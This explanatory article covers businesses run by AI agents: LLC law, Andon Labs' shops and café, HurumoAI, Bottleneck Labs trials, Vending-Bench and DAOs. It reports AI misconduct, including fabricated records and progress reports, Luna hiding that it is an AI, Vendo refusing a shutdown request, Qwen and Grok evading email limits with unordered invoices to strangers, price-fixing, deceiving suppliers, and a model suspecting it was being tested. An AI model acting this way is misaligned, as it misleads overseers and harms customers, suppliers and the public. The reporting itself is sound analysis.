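Many states base their LLC laws on a model statute that dissolves a company after 90 consecutive days without members. Bayern argues that the founder can write into the operating agreement that the company will continue, because the statute does not list this rule among the provisions an agreement cannot change. Bayern also proposed a way around the rule, in which the founder creates two companies, makes each a member of the other and then leaves both. Each company still has a member, so the 90 days never begin.

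Matthew Scherer, a lawyer, disputed Bayern's reading in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018). An operating agreement is an agreement among members, so it is unclear how it could bind anyone once they have all gone. The 90 days also seem intended for finding a new member, for instance after a sole owner dies, and a judge may doubt that legislators meant to allow companies without people. Bayern replied in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (2019) that courts cannot set aside the text of a company statute just because the result is strange. His textual argument is strong, and the two-company version avoids the problem of an agreement without members. But the *Samuels* ruling shows that judges can look past a novel arrangement to the people who set it up and profit from it.

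Lynn LoPucki, then a law professor at UCLA, accepted that Bayern's method works and thought it dangerous. *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) predicts that companies controlled only by software would do best in crime and terrorism, because the threat of prison does not deter a program. A company would also give the program a legal identity, so people could deal with it without knowing that no human was in charge. LoPucki doubted that any one government could stop this. American states often do not know who controls the companies they register, and competition for registration fees discourages them from asking. A company can also move its registration to another state or country if the rules change.

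This warning's claim that a company makes the crime easier is weak. The thief who robbed bZx did not need one, and software can hold cryptocurrency without any legal status. Human criminals already hide behind shell companies. A registered company also gives victims something to sue and, if it has a bank account, something to seize. LoPucki's point about identity is harder to dismiss, because a program cannot rent a warehouse or open a bank account without a legal person to act for it, and the founder may be out of reach by the time the program does harm.

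No court is known to have ruled on a memberless company run by software, so Bayern's reading of the statutes and LoPucki's prediction remain untested.

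## Project Vend, Andon Market and the Stockholm café: shops run by an AI manager

Software manages a few real businesses, but people own them and sign their leases. Since 2025 Andon Labs, an AI safety company in San Francisco, has put AI agents in charge of an office snack shop, a gift shop and a café. The company had already built Vending-Bench, a test in which a language model runs a simulated vending machine. According to Antena 3's *Prima cafenea din lume administrată de AI are probleme*, the company is preparing for a future in which AI runs organizations autonomously.

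### A fridge in an office

The first shop was Project Vend, which Andon Labs set up with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. For about a month in spring 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop consisted of a small fridge, some baskets and a tablet for self-checkout. The agent, which the staff nicknamed Claudius, had to keep the shop stocked, set prices and avoid bankruptcy.

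Claudius could search the web, keep notes, change prices and talk to customers on Slack, a workplace chat service. It needed the notes because the shop's full history would not fit in its context window, the limited amount of text a language model can take in at once. It also had an email tool for ordering goods and asking for physical help, but the tool could not send real emails. Andon Labs employees restocked the fridge, and the company also played the wholesaler without telling Claudius.

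Claudius was good at finding suppliers, even for Dutch chocolate milk, and it refused when employees asked for harmful substances. It was much worse at making money. A customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, when six cans cost $15 online, and Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. It charged $3 for Coke Zero next to a staff fridge where the same drink was free. For a while it told customers to pay into an account it had made up.

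The shop lost money, and metal cubes caused the steepest drop in its value. An employee had asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, and others wanted one too. Claudius quoted prices without looking up the cost, bought a lot of cubes and sold them for less than it had paid. It also gave a 25 percent discount to Anthropic employees, who were nearly all of its customers. When one of them pointed this out, Claudius agreed and said it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

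On 31 March, Claudius described a conversation about restocking with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee named Sarah. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service and claimed to have signed its contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the fictional address of the Simpsons. The next morning, it promised to deliver orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. After employees replied that a language model cannot wear clothes, Claudius tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security staff.

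Claudius then worked out that it was April Fool's Day. Its notes described a meeting at which security told it that someone had altered it, as a joke, to believe it was human. No such meeting took place, but Claudius repeated the explanation to employees and went back to work. Anthropic does not know what caused the episode or how Claudius recovered. For a business, the false entry is more worrying than the claim about the blazer, because Claudius kept track of its cash in the same notes.

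### Procedures and a chief executive

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025) describes a second phase with newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, compare suppliers in a web browser and collect payment before ordering. The designers also made it research the price and delivery time before answering a customer's request for a new product. Prices rose and waits grew longer, but the quotes were more realistic.

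Claudius also got an AI chief executive called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and had to approve financial decisions. In one message, Cash ruled out any price with a margin below 50 percent and set a revenue target of $15,000 for the quarter. It reported $2,649.20 so far and miscalculated the difference between the two figures by about $64.

After Cash arrived, discounts fell by about 80 percent and Claudius gave away half as many items. But when Claudius asked to treat a customer leniently, Cash approved about eight times as often as it refused. It refused more than 100 requests, so it must have approved over 800. Cash also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, which cost the shop the whole sale, while a discount costs only part of the margin. Some nights the two agents filled their chat channel with messages about "eternal transcendence".

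Anthropic thinks Cash may even have held the business back, because it ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and shared many of its weaknesses. Suppose customers ask for 100 deals that would lose money, and Claudius is inclined to grant 40 of them. A superior who was equally lenient but judged independently would approve about 40% of those, or 16 deals, but one with the same weaknesses might approve all 40. A rule that compares each price with what the shop paid can stop every one of them, provided the agent applies it, because a persuasive customer cannot change the purchase price.

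This explanation is convincing, but Anthropic changed the models, tools and instructions during the same months, so it could not measure the effect of each change. Its employees had also begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals. A second new agent, Clothius, probably helped by taking over custom merchandise, leaving Claudius to sell food and drink. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports that Clothius made over 40 percent on stress balls but lost 50 percent on each branded hat. Even some tungsten cubes became profitable after Andon Labs bought a machine to engrave them.

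The business also opened in New York and London. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's chart of weekly results shows heavy losses in April and May and steady profits from October. Anthropic does not say in its report whether those profits account for the wages of the people who stocked the shelves or the cost of running the models.

### An impostor, an onion contract and an illegal wage

The new procedures did not help with requests that had little to do with snack prices. During a vote on a name for the chief executive, an employee named Mihir suggested "Big Dawg". A colleague told Claudius, without evidence, that their entire part of the organization had voted for this, and then proposed changing the name to "Big Mihir". Claudius announced that Mihir had been elected as the actual chief executive, and the people running the project had to intervene and give the post to Seymour Cash. A DAO's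 voting contract would at least have counted the votes itself rather than rely on one person's report of them.

Another employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Cash drafted terms for 400 pounds at 65 cents a pound. The employee would buy the onions directly, and one side would pay the other the difference between that price and the market price. If onions had cost 80 cents in January, the shop would have owed $60. American law has banned onion futures since 1958, but the two agents dropped the plan only after another staff member told them about the law.

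When an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that employee as a security officer for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. When someone pointed out that it had no authority to hire, Claudius replied that the chief executive would have had to approve the offer anyway. Given Cash's record, that approval would have been a weak safeguard. In each incident, an employee who happened to be in the conversation or the people running the project caught the mistake, but no rule required Claudius to stop and ask them.

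Anthropic also let reporters at The Wall Street Journal test both versions of the system in their newsroom. The reporters talked the agent into giving away its whole stock, and the business went bankrupt, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Il Sole 24 Ore mentions free snacks, a PlayStation 5 and "a sort of socialist revolution". Anthropic suspects that many of these failures happened because the models were trained to be helpful, which makes them act more like a friend than a trader.

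About six months later, journalists at Fortune tried to break another Andon Labs agent, Vendo, which had to buy supplies for a conference (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*). Vendo refused to order firearms and rejected a request on forged hotel letterhead that named senior Fortune staff. But when it had dozens of requests at once, it lost track of several orders and recorded purchases it had not made. It then ordered everything the night before the conference, and the goods arrived just in time.

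One Fortune employee asked Vendo to shut itself down and hand control to a person, and it refused. An agent that any customer could switch off would be easy to sabotage, so the refusal is less ominous than it sounds. The test did not show whether Vendo would have accepted the same instruction from Andon Labs.

### Andon Market

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a shop in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district. Spider's Web's *Jedyny taki sklep na świecie. Żabka Nano przy tym się chowa* (2026) reports that the company signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month. It put Luna, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, in charge of the shop and gave it $100,000 and a bank card. According to PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*, Luna could use the space for anything as long as it made a profit.

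NBC News reported that the company's staff set up the technical systems, opened bank and email accounts, and told Luna that its first priorities included hiring an employee and deciding what to sell. Luna then chose the stock, designed the brand, and set prices and opening hours. It found painters through the review site Yelp, instructed them by phone and paid them, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*.

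Luna also advertised jobs and interviewed candidates. It did not always tell them that it was an AI. daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF* says Luna withheld this when it judged that the truth would hurt its chances of hiring someone. When one candidate apologised for not being able to see the interviewer's face, Luna admitted that it did not have one.

By late April the shop had three employees. The New York Times' *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026) reports that Luna paid Felix Johnson $24 an hour and two women $22, with no benefits. When the newspaper asked about the difference, Luna replied that Johnson had more experience, but it did not explain the lack of benefits.

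Mistakes in the staff schedule closed the shop for several days. Luna also kept ordering candles. SFist's *AI Store Manager Paying Female Employees Less, Can't Stop Ordering Candles* (2026) reports that Luna bought 1,000 toilet-seat covers for the bathroom, then mistook them for stock and put them on sale. The goods had no price labels, so customers had to pick up a telephone and ask Luna for prices, such as $28 for a mug.

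Luna was harder to exploit than Claudius. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* describes a customer who tried and failed to bargain over a $75 hoodie and to find out the shop's margins. A clerk told IEEE Spectrum, in an interview that Slashdot quotes, that Luna was a "decent manager" and flexible about time off. But he sometimes ignored its instructions, and said "It's almost like I'm running the store." Luna repeatedly mistook an electrical cover in photographs of the floor for a loose coaster and asked him to pick it up.

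#### The money

Luna predicted a profit within three months. The founders called that unlikely in KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. The shop had lost $13,000 by late April. In September, an SFGate reporter saw on the shop's monitors that $60,000 of the original $100,000 was left. There were no other customers when he arrived, and the shop's sales were far below the cost of running the AI.

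The real loss was probably larger than $40,000. Five months' rent comes to $37,500, and two full-time employees at $22 an hour would cost about $38,000 over the same period. Unless sales were much higher than reporters saw, Andon Labs must have paid some of these bills from other funds. Johnson had told Axios in April that the shop's backers would cover rent and operations for three years so Luna could learn without pressure to make a profit.

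Luna's break-even estimate of about $500 a day also looks too low if it refers to sales. Rent is $250 a day, and one employee for eight hours costs at least $176, which leaves at most $74 to buy the goods and pay for the model.

#### The first dismissal

In the summer, one employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts, which kept the shop shut for hours. Luna had written an attendance policy in the spring. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna lost track of this policy, so for months it gave warnings and arranged extra training but took no formal action.

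Luna had trouble controlling the employee in other ways. Barmann (2026) reports in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* that Luna approved a trip to buy snacks with the company card, then changed its mind, but the employee bought them anyway. Another time, Luna wrote "STOP" when the employee was about to leave the shop unattended.

Eventually Andon Labs asked Luna to search its memory for the rules and consider whether the employee was still a good fit. Luna recommended dismissal, and Andon Labs staff reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. According to Dagens PS's *Kom för sent till jobbet*, they could have blocked it if it had been illegal or unethical, but they thought it was justified.

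Asked whether it could fire people, Luna had answered "technically yes" in an April blog post published under its name (Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*). In practice, Andon Labs chose when to raise the question of firing someone and worded it in a way that left little doubt about the answer. Barmann also thought the humans had led Luna to its decision. The owner of an ordinary shop might prompt a hesitant manager in the same way, but a human manager probably wouldn't need to be told that an attendance policy existed.

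The company's co-founder Lukas Petersson said that a human boss would probably have acted much sooner, and that the case did not show that AI managers are more ruthless. One dismissal is not much evidence either way, since Luna delayed partly because it forgot its rules. It quickly recommended a replacement who was possibly under-qualified and had missed the first interview.

### The Stockholm café

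Andon Labs also opened a café in Stockholm in April 2026, managed by an agent called Mona that ran on Google's Gemini. The company signed the lease itself and gave Mona a budget of about $21,000. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) describes Mona's simple instructions to run a profitable café, be friendly and easygoing, and work out the details itself.

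Mona arranged electricity and internet, opened accounts with wholesalers and hired baristas after phone interviews. One of them, Kajetan Grzelczak, first thought the advertisement was a joke because it appeared on 1 April, according to Geekweek's *"Moja szefowa to AI". Mona zarządza kawiarnią w Sztokholmie*.

Many Swedish official services require BankID, an electronic identity that belongs to a person. The police's online service for outdoor seating permits did not, so Mona could apply through it. Mona enclosed a sketch of the street, which it had never seen, and the police sent the application back for revision. Mona eventually got the permit.

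Mona's purchasing was worse than Luna's. It ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove and suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, but dropped the idea when the staff warned that the eggs would probably explode. It also bought 6,000 napkins, 3,000 rubber gloves and many kilos of canned tomatoes for sandwiches that needed fresh ones. Baristas put the strangest purchases on a shelf where customers could see them. On some days Mona ordered too much bread, and on others it ordered too late, so the staff had to take sandwiches off the menu. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed the context window, because Mona lost track of old orders once they dropped out of it.

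Mona also sent instructions at night, forgot requests for leave and asked employees to pay expenses with their own money. Grzelczak still told reporters that he preferred Mona to managers at other cafés. In Dagens PS's *Stockholms-fiket som drivs av AI-Mona*, he praises its communication and his freedom to add things to the menu. Lukas Petersson told Fortune that the café had passed an inspection by Sweden's labour authorities.

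Some of Mona's mistakes affected people who had no part in the experiment. After a mistake, it often sent suppliers several emails headed "EMERGENCY" to change or cancel an order. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, called it unethical to take up the time of suppliers and police in this way, and argued that a person should approve any message that affects outsiders. Human owners also send bad applications, but unlike Mona, they have usually seen the street outside their café. Willison's rule would make the experiment less autonomous, but Mona could still set the menu and prices without approval, and Andon Labs would bear the losses from any mistakes.

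#### From too much food to none

Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026) reports that by May the café had taken in more than $5,700 and had less than $5,000 of its budget left. Much of the spending had gone on one-off opening costs, but the café kept losing money. By the time Andon Labs replaced Gemini with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, it had spent about $38,000 against $9,000 in revenue, according to *הסיוט הגדול הגיע* (פוהורילס, 2026). That spending exceeds the original budget and revenue combined, about $30,000, so the company must have added money or left bills unpaid.

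The café remained unprofitable under the new model. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, found that it was still open in November but had fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many days, running Mona cost as much as the café took in, or more. Even ten purchases at $6 each would bring in $60, not enough to pay a barista for the day.

Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* (2026) relays one reason given by a barista, Rubel Ali. In the summer the café was throwing away unsold pastries, so Mona stopped ordering pastries and fresh food altogether. The only thing left to eat was a wrapped chocolate ball that kept at room temperature. Office workers and families came in at lunchtime, asked for food and left, and some said they would not come back.

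Suppose the café buys 20 buns for $1.50 each and sells 12 of them for $4 each. It throws away eight but still makes $18, and some of the 12 customers also buy coffee. Ordering no buns would eliminate the waste, but the café would lose the $18 and those coffee sales. Mona had been told to make a profit, but it acted as if its goal were to avoid waste.

### What people kept

The AI managers of the three shops had less control than Lukas Petersson described in June 2026, when he told Fortune that his company's agents ran businesses without any human "decision-makers".

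| | Project Vend | Andon Market | Stockholm café |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments | A person checked every purchase | Andon Labs approved significant purchases and set a $100,000 cap | Mona ordered supplies from a budget that Andon Labs provided |
| Premises | Anthropic's offices | Andon Labs signed the lease | Andon Labs signed the lease |
| Legal employer | None, because the shop had no staff of its own | Andon Labs | Presumably Andon Labs, since software cannot be a legal employer |
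| Restarts and rule changes | Anthropic and Andon Labs rewrote prompts, replaced models and removed the impostor | Andon Labs chose the model, repaired tools and reminded Luna of its policy | Andon Labs replaced Gemini with an OpenAI model |
| Last reported state | Profitable in late 2025 | Open in September 2026, no profit | Open in November 2026, no profit |

The employment arrangement protected people from the agents' errors. If Luna cancelled a shift, Andon Labs' staff sorted out the pay, and the company says that nobody's livelihood depends on an AI's judgement alone. The arrangement also gives customers someone to hold responsible. Emrah Karakaya, a researcher at Stockholm's KTH Royal Institute of Technology, asked who would be to blame if the café gave a customer food poisoning. A court would probably look first to the company that signed the lease and put Mona in charge.

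Accounts differ on how closely people supervised Luna. SFGate's reporter wrote that humans still had to approve any decision it made. The post under Luna's name claims that it handled everyday business without prior approval, including orders of tinned seafood and greeting cards. NBC reported that people approved significant purchases. The three accounts are compatible if SFGate exaggerated, but a language model's description of its own supervision is weak evidence.

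Most of what is known about the three shops comes from the companies that ran them. Anthropic published the results of Project Vend, which tested its own models. Most details of the dismissal come from Andon Labs, which in September 2026 announced Pion, a service that lets other people hand their businesses to its agents. Andon Labs has disclosed embarrassing mistakes, but those also bring publicity, and Barmann called the shop a marketing tool. Reporters have confirmed the empty premises, the odd stock and some of the sales figures. No outside auditor appears to have examined any of the shops' accounts.

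No one outside the two companies has counted how often people stepped in. Thirteen days after Andon Market opened, a commenter on the forum Hacker News asked for logs that separated human decisions from Luna's. A reply posted in Luna's name gave a few examples but no logs.

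## HurumoAI and other companies staffed by AI agents

The AI managers in San Francisco and Stockholm needed people to stock shelves and make coffee, but a company that only makes software has no such work. In the summer of 2025, the journalist Evan Ratliff founded a software company, HurumoAI, in which all five of his colleagues were AI agents. It became the subject of his podcast. According to the Online Journalism Awards' *Shell Game*, he was testing a claim by tech entrepreneurs, including OpenAI's Sam Altman, that one person would soon be able to run a billion-dollar company.

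Kyle Law was the chief executive, Megan Flores ran sales and marketing, Ash ran technology, Jennifer ran human resources, and Tyler was a junior salesman. All five worked through Lindy, a platform that gave them email addresses, Slack accounts and phone numbers. Ratliff mostly ran them on the newest Claude model, with cheaper models for simple decisions such as whether to answer an email.

### How an invented degree became a memory

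Each agent had its own memory. Kyle's was a Google document that recorded everything that had happened to it since June 2025, in order of date. In Clearer Thinking's *What happens when your co-workers are AIs* (2026), Ratliff puts its length at about 300 pages and explains how Kyle acquired a past:

1. Ratliff's instructions described Kyle only as a start-up type who was thinking of co-founding a company.
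2. On the phone, Ratliff asked Kyle to say more about itself. It replied that it had gone to Stanford and worked at two start-ups, one of them in financial technology.
3. The system added this conversation to the memory document.
4. Kyle consulted the document in later conversations and found the Stanford degree listed alongside things that had really happened.
5. When someone asked about its past again, Kyle repeated the story, and the system recorded it once more.

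The document did not separate what Kyle had done from what Kyle had merely said. The agents also made things up when reporting on their work, which can do more harm than an imaginary degree. Rock-Torcivia (2026), in *A journalist created a startup run almost entirely by AI agents*, describes how Ash reported in detail that the app's performance on phones had risen by 40 percent, when nobody had done any development. Kyle claimed that the company had raised a seven-figure investment.

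A false report could also spread between agents, because each one's memory included its conversations with the others. If Ash told Kyle about the 40 percent on Slack, the figure would enter both memories, and Kyle might pass it on to Megan. Ratliff could then ask all three and get the same number, even though Ash had made it up.

Strangers could plant false memories in the agents. Ratliff found that if someone wrote to Kyle about a trip they had supposedly taken together, Kyle would confirm the trip, make up details about where they had eaten, and store the friendship in its memory. The stranger could then ask for information about the company. Ratliff told the agents not to give away secrets, but he couldn't reliably stop them from treating strangers as people they knew.

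In Scientific American's *What happens when you let AI agents run an entire start-up*, Ratliff guesses that about 10 percent of what the agents told him was made up. Even if that is right, he had to check far more than 10 percent, because he did not know which reports were false.

### A joke about an outing

The agents did nothing until an event triggered them, such as an email, a calendar alert or a Slack message. But once a conversation started, they had trouble ending it. When Ratliff joked about a company offsite, they exchanged more than 150 messages about venues and dates in two hours, using up $30 of credit.

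Ratliff's joke triggered the first replies, but each reply was also a Slack message, so it triggered the other agents in turn. If all five agents had answered Ratliff and then every message from one another, they would have sent 5 messages in the first round, 20 in the second and 80 in the third, and their total would have passed 150 during the fourth. In practice they were slower, but they had no instructions about when to stop. Ratliff said such conversations could go on until the platform's credits ran out.

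He later told agents to speak only once or twice in some conversations. This limit prevents another runaway conversation, but it also cuts off useful discussions that need more messages.

### An app with users but no income

The agents did build an app, Sloth Surf, for people who are about to waste time online. The user says what she was going to look at, and an agent looks at it for her and emails a summary. The agents wrote all the code and had a working prototype within three months. Thousands of people had used the app by February 2026, according to Ratliff, but by May the company had neither earned nor raised any money.

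Ratliff found the agents most useful for tasks with a clear end. Kyle could find hundreds of investors, put them in a spreadsheet and email each one a pitch within 15 minutes, though some of the addresses were wrong. Delegating work that required continuing judgement took Ratliff longer than doing it himself. If someone emailed an idea for a new product, an agent that could build it would start building it without considering whether the company should.

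The agents had even more trouble managing a person. HurumoAI hired a human intern, Julia, who knew that her supervisors would be AI agents. They gave her tasks and forgot about them, and Jennifer once sent her 11 messages in a minute. Megan dismissed her by voicemail, then wrote to her on Slack as if Julia still worked there. But Julia said she felt less judged by the agents than by human colleagues and was more comfortable sharing ideas with them.

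Outsiders also limited what the agents could do. LinkedIn, which bans automated accounts, soon removed all the agents' accounts except Kyle's, which collected over 300 connections. LinkedIn's marketing department then invited Ratliff and Kyle to speak to more than 500 employees by video, and the company banned Kyle the next day.

Kyle was chief executive but had little real control, because Ratliff assigned the roles and wrote the instructions. When Ratliff decided to replace Kyle with Megan, he raised the change with Megan by phone. Megan said it did not want to act behind Kyle's back and often ended these calls by claiming to have another meeting. The reluctance surprised Ratliff, who had expected flattery and agreement.

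HurumoAI was also material for a comic podcast, and Ratliff chose which incidents to tell. He has warned that nobody can judge an agent's behaviour without seeing its full instructions, because small changes in them have large effects. This applies to his own company too, since he had told Kyle to be a start-up founder, and a model might be expected to invent a Stanford degree and a large investment for that role. He also considers one long chronological document a poor way to store memories, so a better system might have prevented some of the confusion.

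### Bottleneck Labs: real money and one sentence of instructions

Bottleneck Labs, a firm that publishes experiments with AI agents, gave its agents much simpler instructions. The firm's *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business* describes a 24-hour trial in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took over GutCheck, an iPhone app with 61 users. The agent, named Saul, had a computer, an email account, $350 and the instruction "Grow this business as much as possible, now."

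Saul improved some of the code, then spent most of the day looking for a way to advertise. Bot checks kept it off sites such as Reddit, and login errors hindered its attempts to buy advertisements. At one point the web browser used up the computer's memory, and Saul lost three of the 24 hours. Saul's most successful approach was to email the founder of a patient support group, who agreed to post about the app on its behalf.

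As the deadline approached, Saul spent $99.50 on a campaign to recruit 50 paid testers and encouraged them to buy the app. Saul also sent many emails to people who had tried an early version and changed the price six times in 12 hours, ending at zero. The app finished with 66 users and no new revenue. Even if the campaign brought in all five new users, each cost about $20. The headline loss of $447 is much larger than the $99.50 that left Saul's accounts. The difference may be the cost of running the model.

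The firm then tried seven models for 72 hours, each with its own computer, bank account and $300. Their prompt was "Make as much money as you can, starting now." Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) gives these totals:

| | All seven agents |
|---|---|
| Money at the start | $2,100.00 |
| Money at the end | $1,740.20 |
| Cost of running the models | about $2,800 |
| Emails sent | 2,797 |
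| Genuine visitors to their sites | 11 |
| Revenue from other people | $0 |

Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 offered to check publicly available code for faults. It sent free reports to the code's owners, and when its email service limited its messages, it paid for another, which soon blocked it. To get around these restrictions, it sent 50 strangers invoices through the payment company Stripe, which emails every invoice to the customer. The invoices totalled $12,350 and were for a more thorough check that the recipients had not ordered and Qwen had not done. xAI's Grok 4.5 also used invoices to get around an email limit, which brought the two models' total to $12,431. Grok had been selling a résumé-writing service to people who had posted on a job-seekers' forum, one of whom complained publicly of getting about three emails a day.

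In its reasoning, Qwen considered whether an uninvited invoice was too aggressive and decided that it was "a legitimate sales action" because the recipients had already had a free report. Bottleneck Labs stopped Qwen and cancelled all the invoices only after strangers complained by email. Willison had proposed after the Stockholm café that a person approve any message that affects outsiders. That rule would have stopped the invoices earlier, but someone would have had to read thousands of emails.

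Most of the agents were idle more than half the time. Muse, Meta's model, put itself to sleep for more than 40 of the 72 hours. The businesses had no customers to serve during these idle periods, although waiting can be reasonable when a business has sent out offers and hopes for replies.

The trials are weak evidence about whether an AI agent can run a profitable company. Few human founders would find a paying customer within three days of starting with $300 and no product, and each model had only one attempt. In its prompts, Bottleneck Labs demanded immediate results and did not mention honesty or the law. A more careful owner would have set limits, but an agent that needs to be told not to bill strangers will probably run into other cases that nobody thought to forbid. Bottleneck Labs also benefits from attention, and its posts lead with the worst behaviour and invite readers to subscribe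 for the next experiment, but it did publish the full record of what the seven agents did.

### A simulated vending machine

Simulations let researchers run the same business many times without affecting real people. The best known is Andon Labs' Vending-Bench. Petersson (2025) reported in *Vending-Bench* that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that failed. A model would misread a delivery schedule or forget an order, and sometimes it got stuck in a loop of irrelevant messages, from which it rarely recovered. These failures did not clearly coincide with the context window filling up, which casts some doubt on Andon Labs' later explanation for the café's lost orders.

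In the current version, Vending-Bench 2, the agent starts with $500 and runs one vending machine for a simulated year. It has to find suppliers, negotiate by email, order stock, set prices and pay a daily fee. Suppliers may cheat, deliver late or go out of business, and customers may demand refunds. The score is the bank balance at the end of the year, averaged over several runs.

Scores have risen quickly. In early 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 led with about $8,000, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*. By September GPT-6 Astra had reached $15,515 on the leaderboard in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, roughly four times Astra's score. The estimate does not come from a human player's results.

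Newer models do not always do better. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 ranked only 12th in November 2026. The model was familiar with the paper about the test and spent the year suspecting that it was in one. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and a customer's complaint as an exam question, and it placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices. Its low score may therefore reflect how it behaves when it suspects a test more than how well it would run a shop.

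#### Competing machines

In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run vending machines at the same location and can email one another. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a game between Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, which wrote to each other under pseudonyms. All three were paying $1.50 for a bottled drink. Sol proposed that none of them sell for less than $2.15, and when the others agreed, it cut its price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch passage that Reece (2026) quotes.

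Suppose the location sells 90 bottles a day, and customers choose the cheapest machine or divide equally if the prices are the same.

| | Sol's sales | Profit per bottle | Sol's daily profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three charge $2.15 | 30 | $0.65 | $19.50 |
| Sol charges $2.14, the others $2.15 | 90 | $0.64 | $57.60 |

Giving up a cent per bottle almost triples Sol's profit until the others respond. In an earlier game, Opus 4.6 had gone further, organising a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3. It also sent competitors to expensive suppliers and later denied doing so.

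The models tested in September did not collude, but all of them deceived suppliers. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 made up price histories to use in negotiations, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 adopted a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. All three made less money with competitors nearby:

| | Average balance alone | Average balance in the Arena |
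|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 |

The Arena averages come from only four games, so the small gap between Grok and Opus there means little.

### Why simulated profits do not carry over

GPT-5.6 Sol earned an average of $9,619 in the simulated year and nothing in either of Bottleneck Labs' trials. The comparison is unfair in one respect, because the simulation covers a year and the trials covered three days. An agent in the simulation can spend weeks testing prices and looking for cheaper suppliers, and one good supplier can then lower its costs for months. A long run also gives errors time to accumulate, as they did in Luna's shop, where a forgotten attendance policy led to hours of lost trading over several months.

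A bigger difference is that the simulated machine has customers from the first day. Fable 5.2 recalled from the paper that each product has a reference price, a base level of sales and a price elasticity, which measures how strongly sales respond to price. If a drink sells 20 cans a day at $2 and its elasticity is 1.5, raising the price by 10 percent reduces sales by about 15 percent, to 17 cans. The agent has to find the best price, but it doesn't have to make people aware of the machine. Saul spent most of its 24 hours trying to make people aware of its business, a problem the café in Stockholm never solved.

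Real customers are also more inventive than simulated ones. Vending-Bench 2 includes dishonest suppliers and demands for refunds, but its designers chose those difficulties in advance. The Wall Street Journal's reporters could keep trying new ploys until the agent gave away its stock, and people who wrote to Kyle could alter what it remembered.

Some of the simulated profit would be illegal to earn in practice. In the United States, competitors who agree on a minimum price can face criminal charges, even if one of them later breaks the agreement. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) notes that Opus 5 set a record while inventing rival bids from suppliers and ignoring refunds. A real shop that did this would risk lawsuits and lose suppliers. TechRepublic cautions that a model may behave differently in a live business, and Fable 5.2's suspicions are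 one reason to think it might. But Qwen sent invoices to real people, so a real setting does not guarantee restraint.

Skyfall AI plans to avoid having to find its first customers by buying an existing business. According to the Swiss news site Bluewin, it wants to buy a small software company for up to $1 million, let its AI handle pricing, marketing, customer support and finance, and double the revenue in six months. Its confidence comes partly from tests in RollerCoaster Tycoon, a video game about running an amusement park, where the visitors are simulated, like the customers in Vending-Bench.

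## AI agents as voters and treasurers in DAOs

A DAO can let AI agents advise its members, vote on their behalf, or hold and spend its money. Members can ignore bad advice and outvote a bad voter, but nobody can reverse a payment on a blockchain, so an agent in charge of the treasury can do the most damage.

### Advising voters

*DAO-enabled decentralized physical AI* (2026) describes language models that sort proposals by subject, summarise them and recommend votes suited to different kinds of members. It suggests that this could raise turnout by making proposals easier to judge, but does not present this as a measured effect.

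Checking proposals for tricks may be more valuable. A model can compare a proposal's description with the code it would run and warn members if they differ. Such a warning might have made someone look at the transfer that emptied BonkDAO's treasury. It would have helped less at Tornado Cash, where the attacker replaced the code after the vote. But a model could still have flagged the function that let the contract delete itself.

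*Toward Web 4.0* (2026), a survey of AI agents on blockchains, covers a system called AgentDAO. It helps people write proposals by turning requests in ordinary language into instructions that a DAO can execute. A member who cannot program could use it to propose paying the security firm, but she would have to trust that it had entered 60,000 dollars and not 600,000.

### An AI voter and 3,383 old proposals

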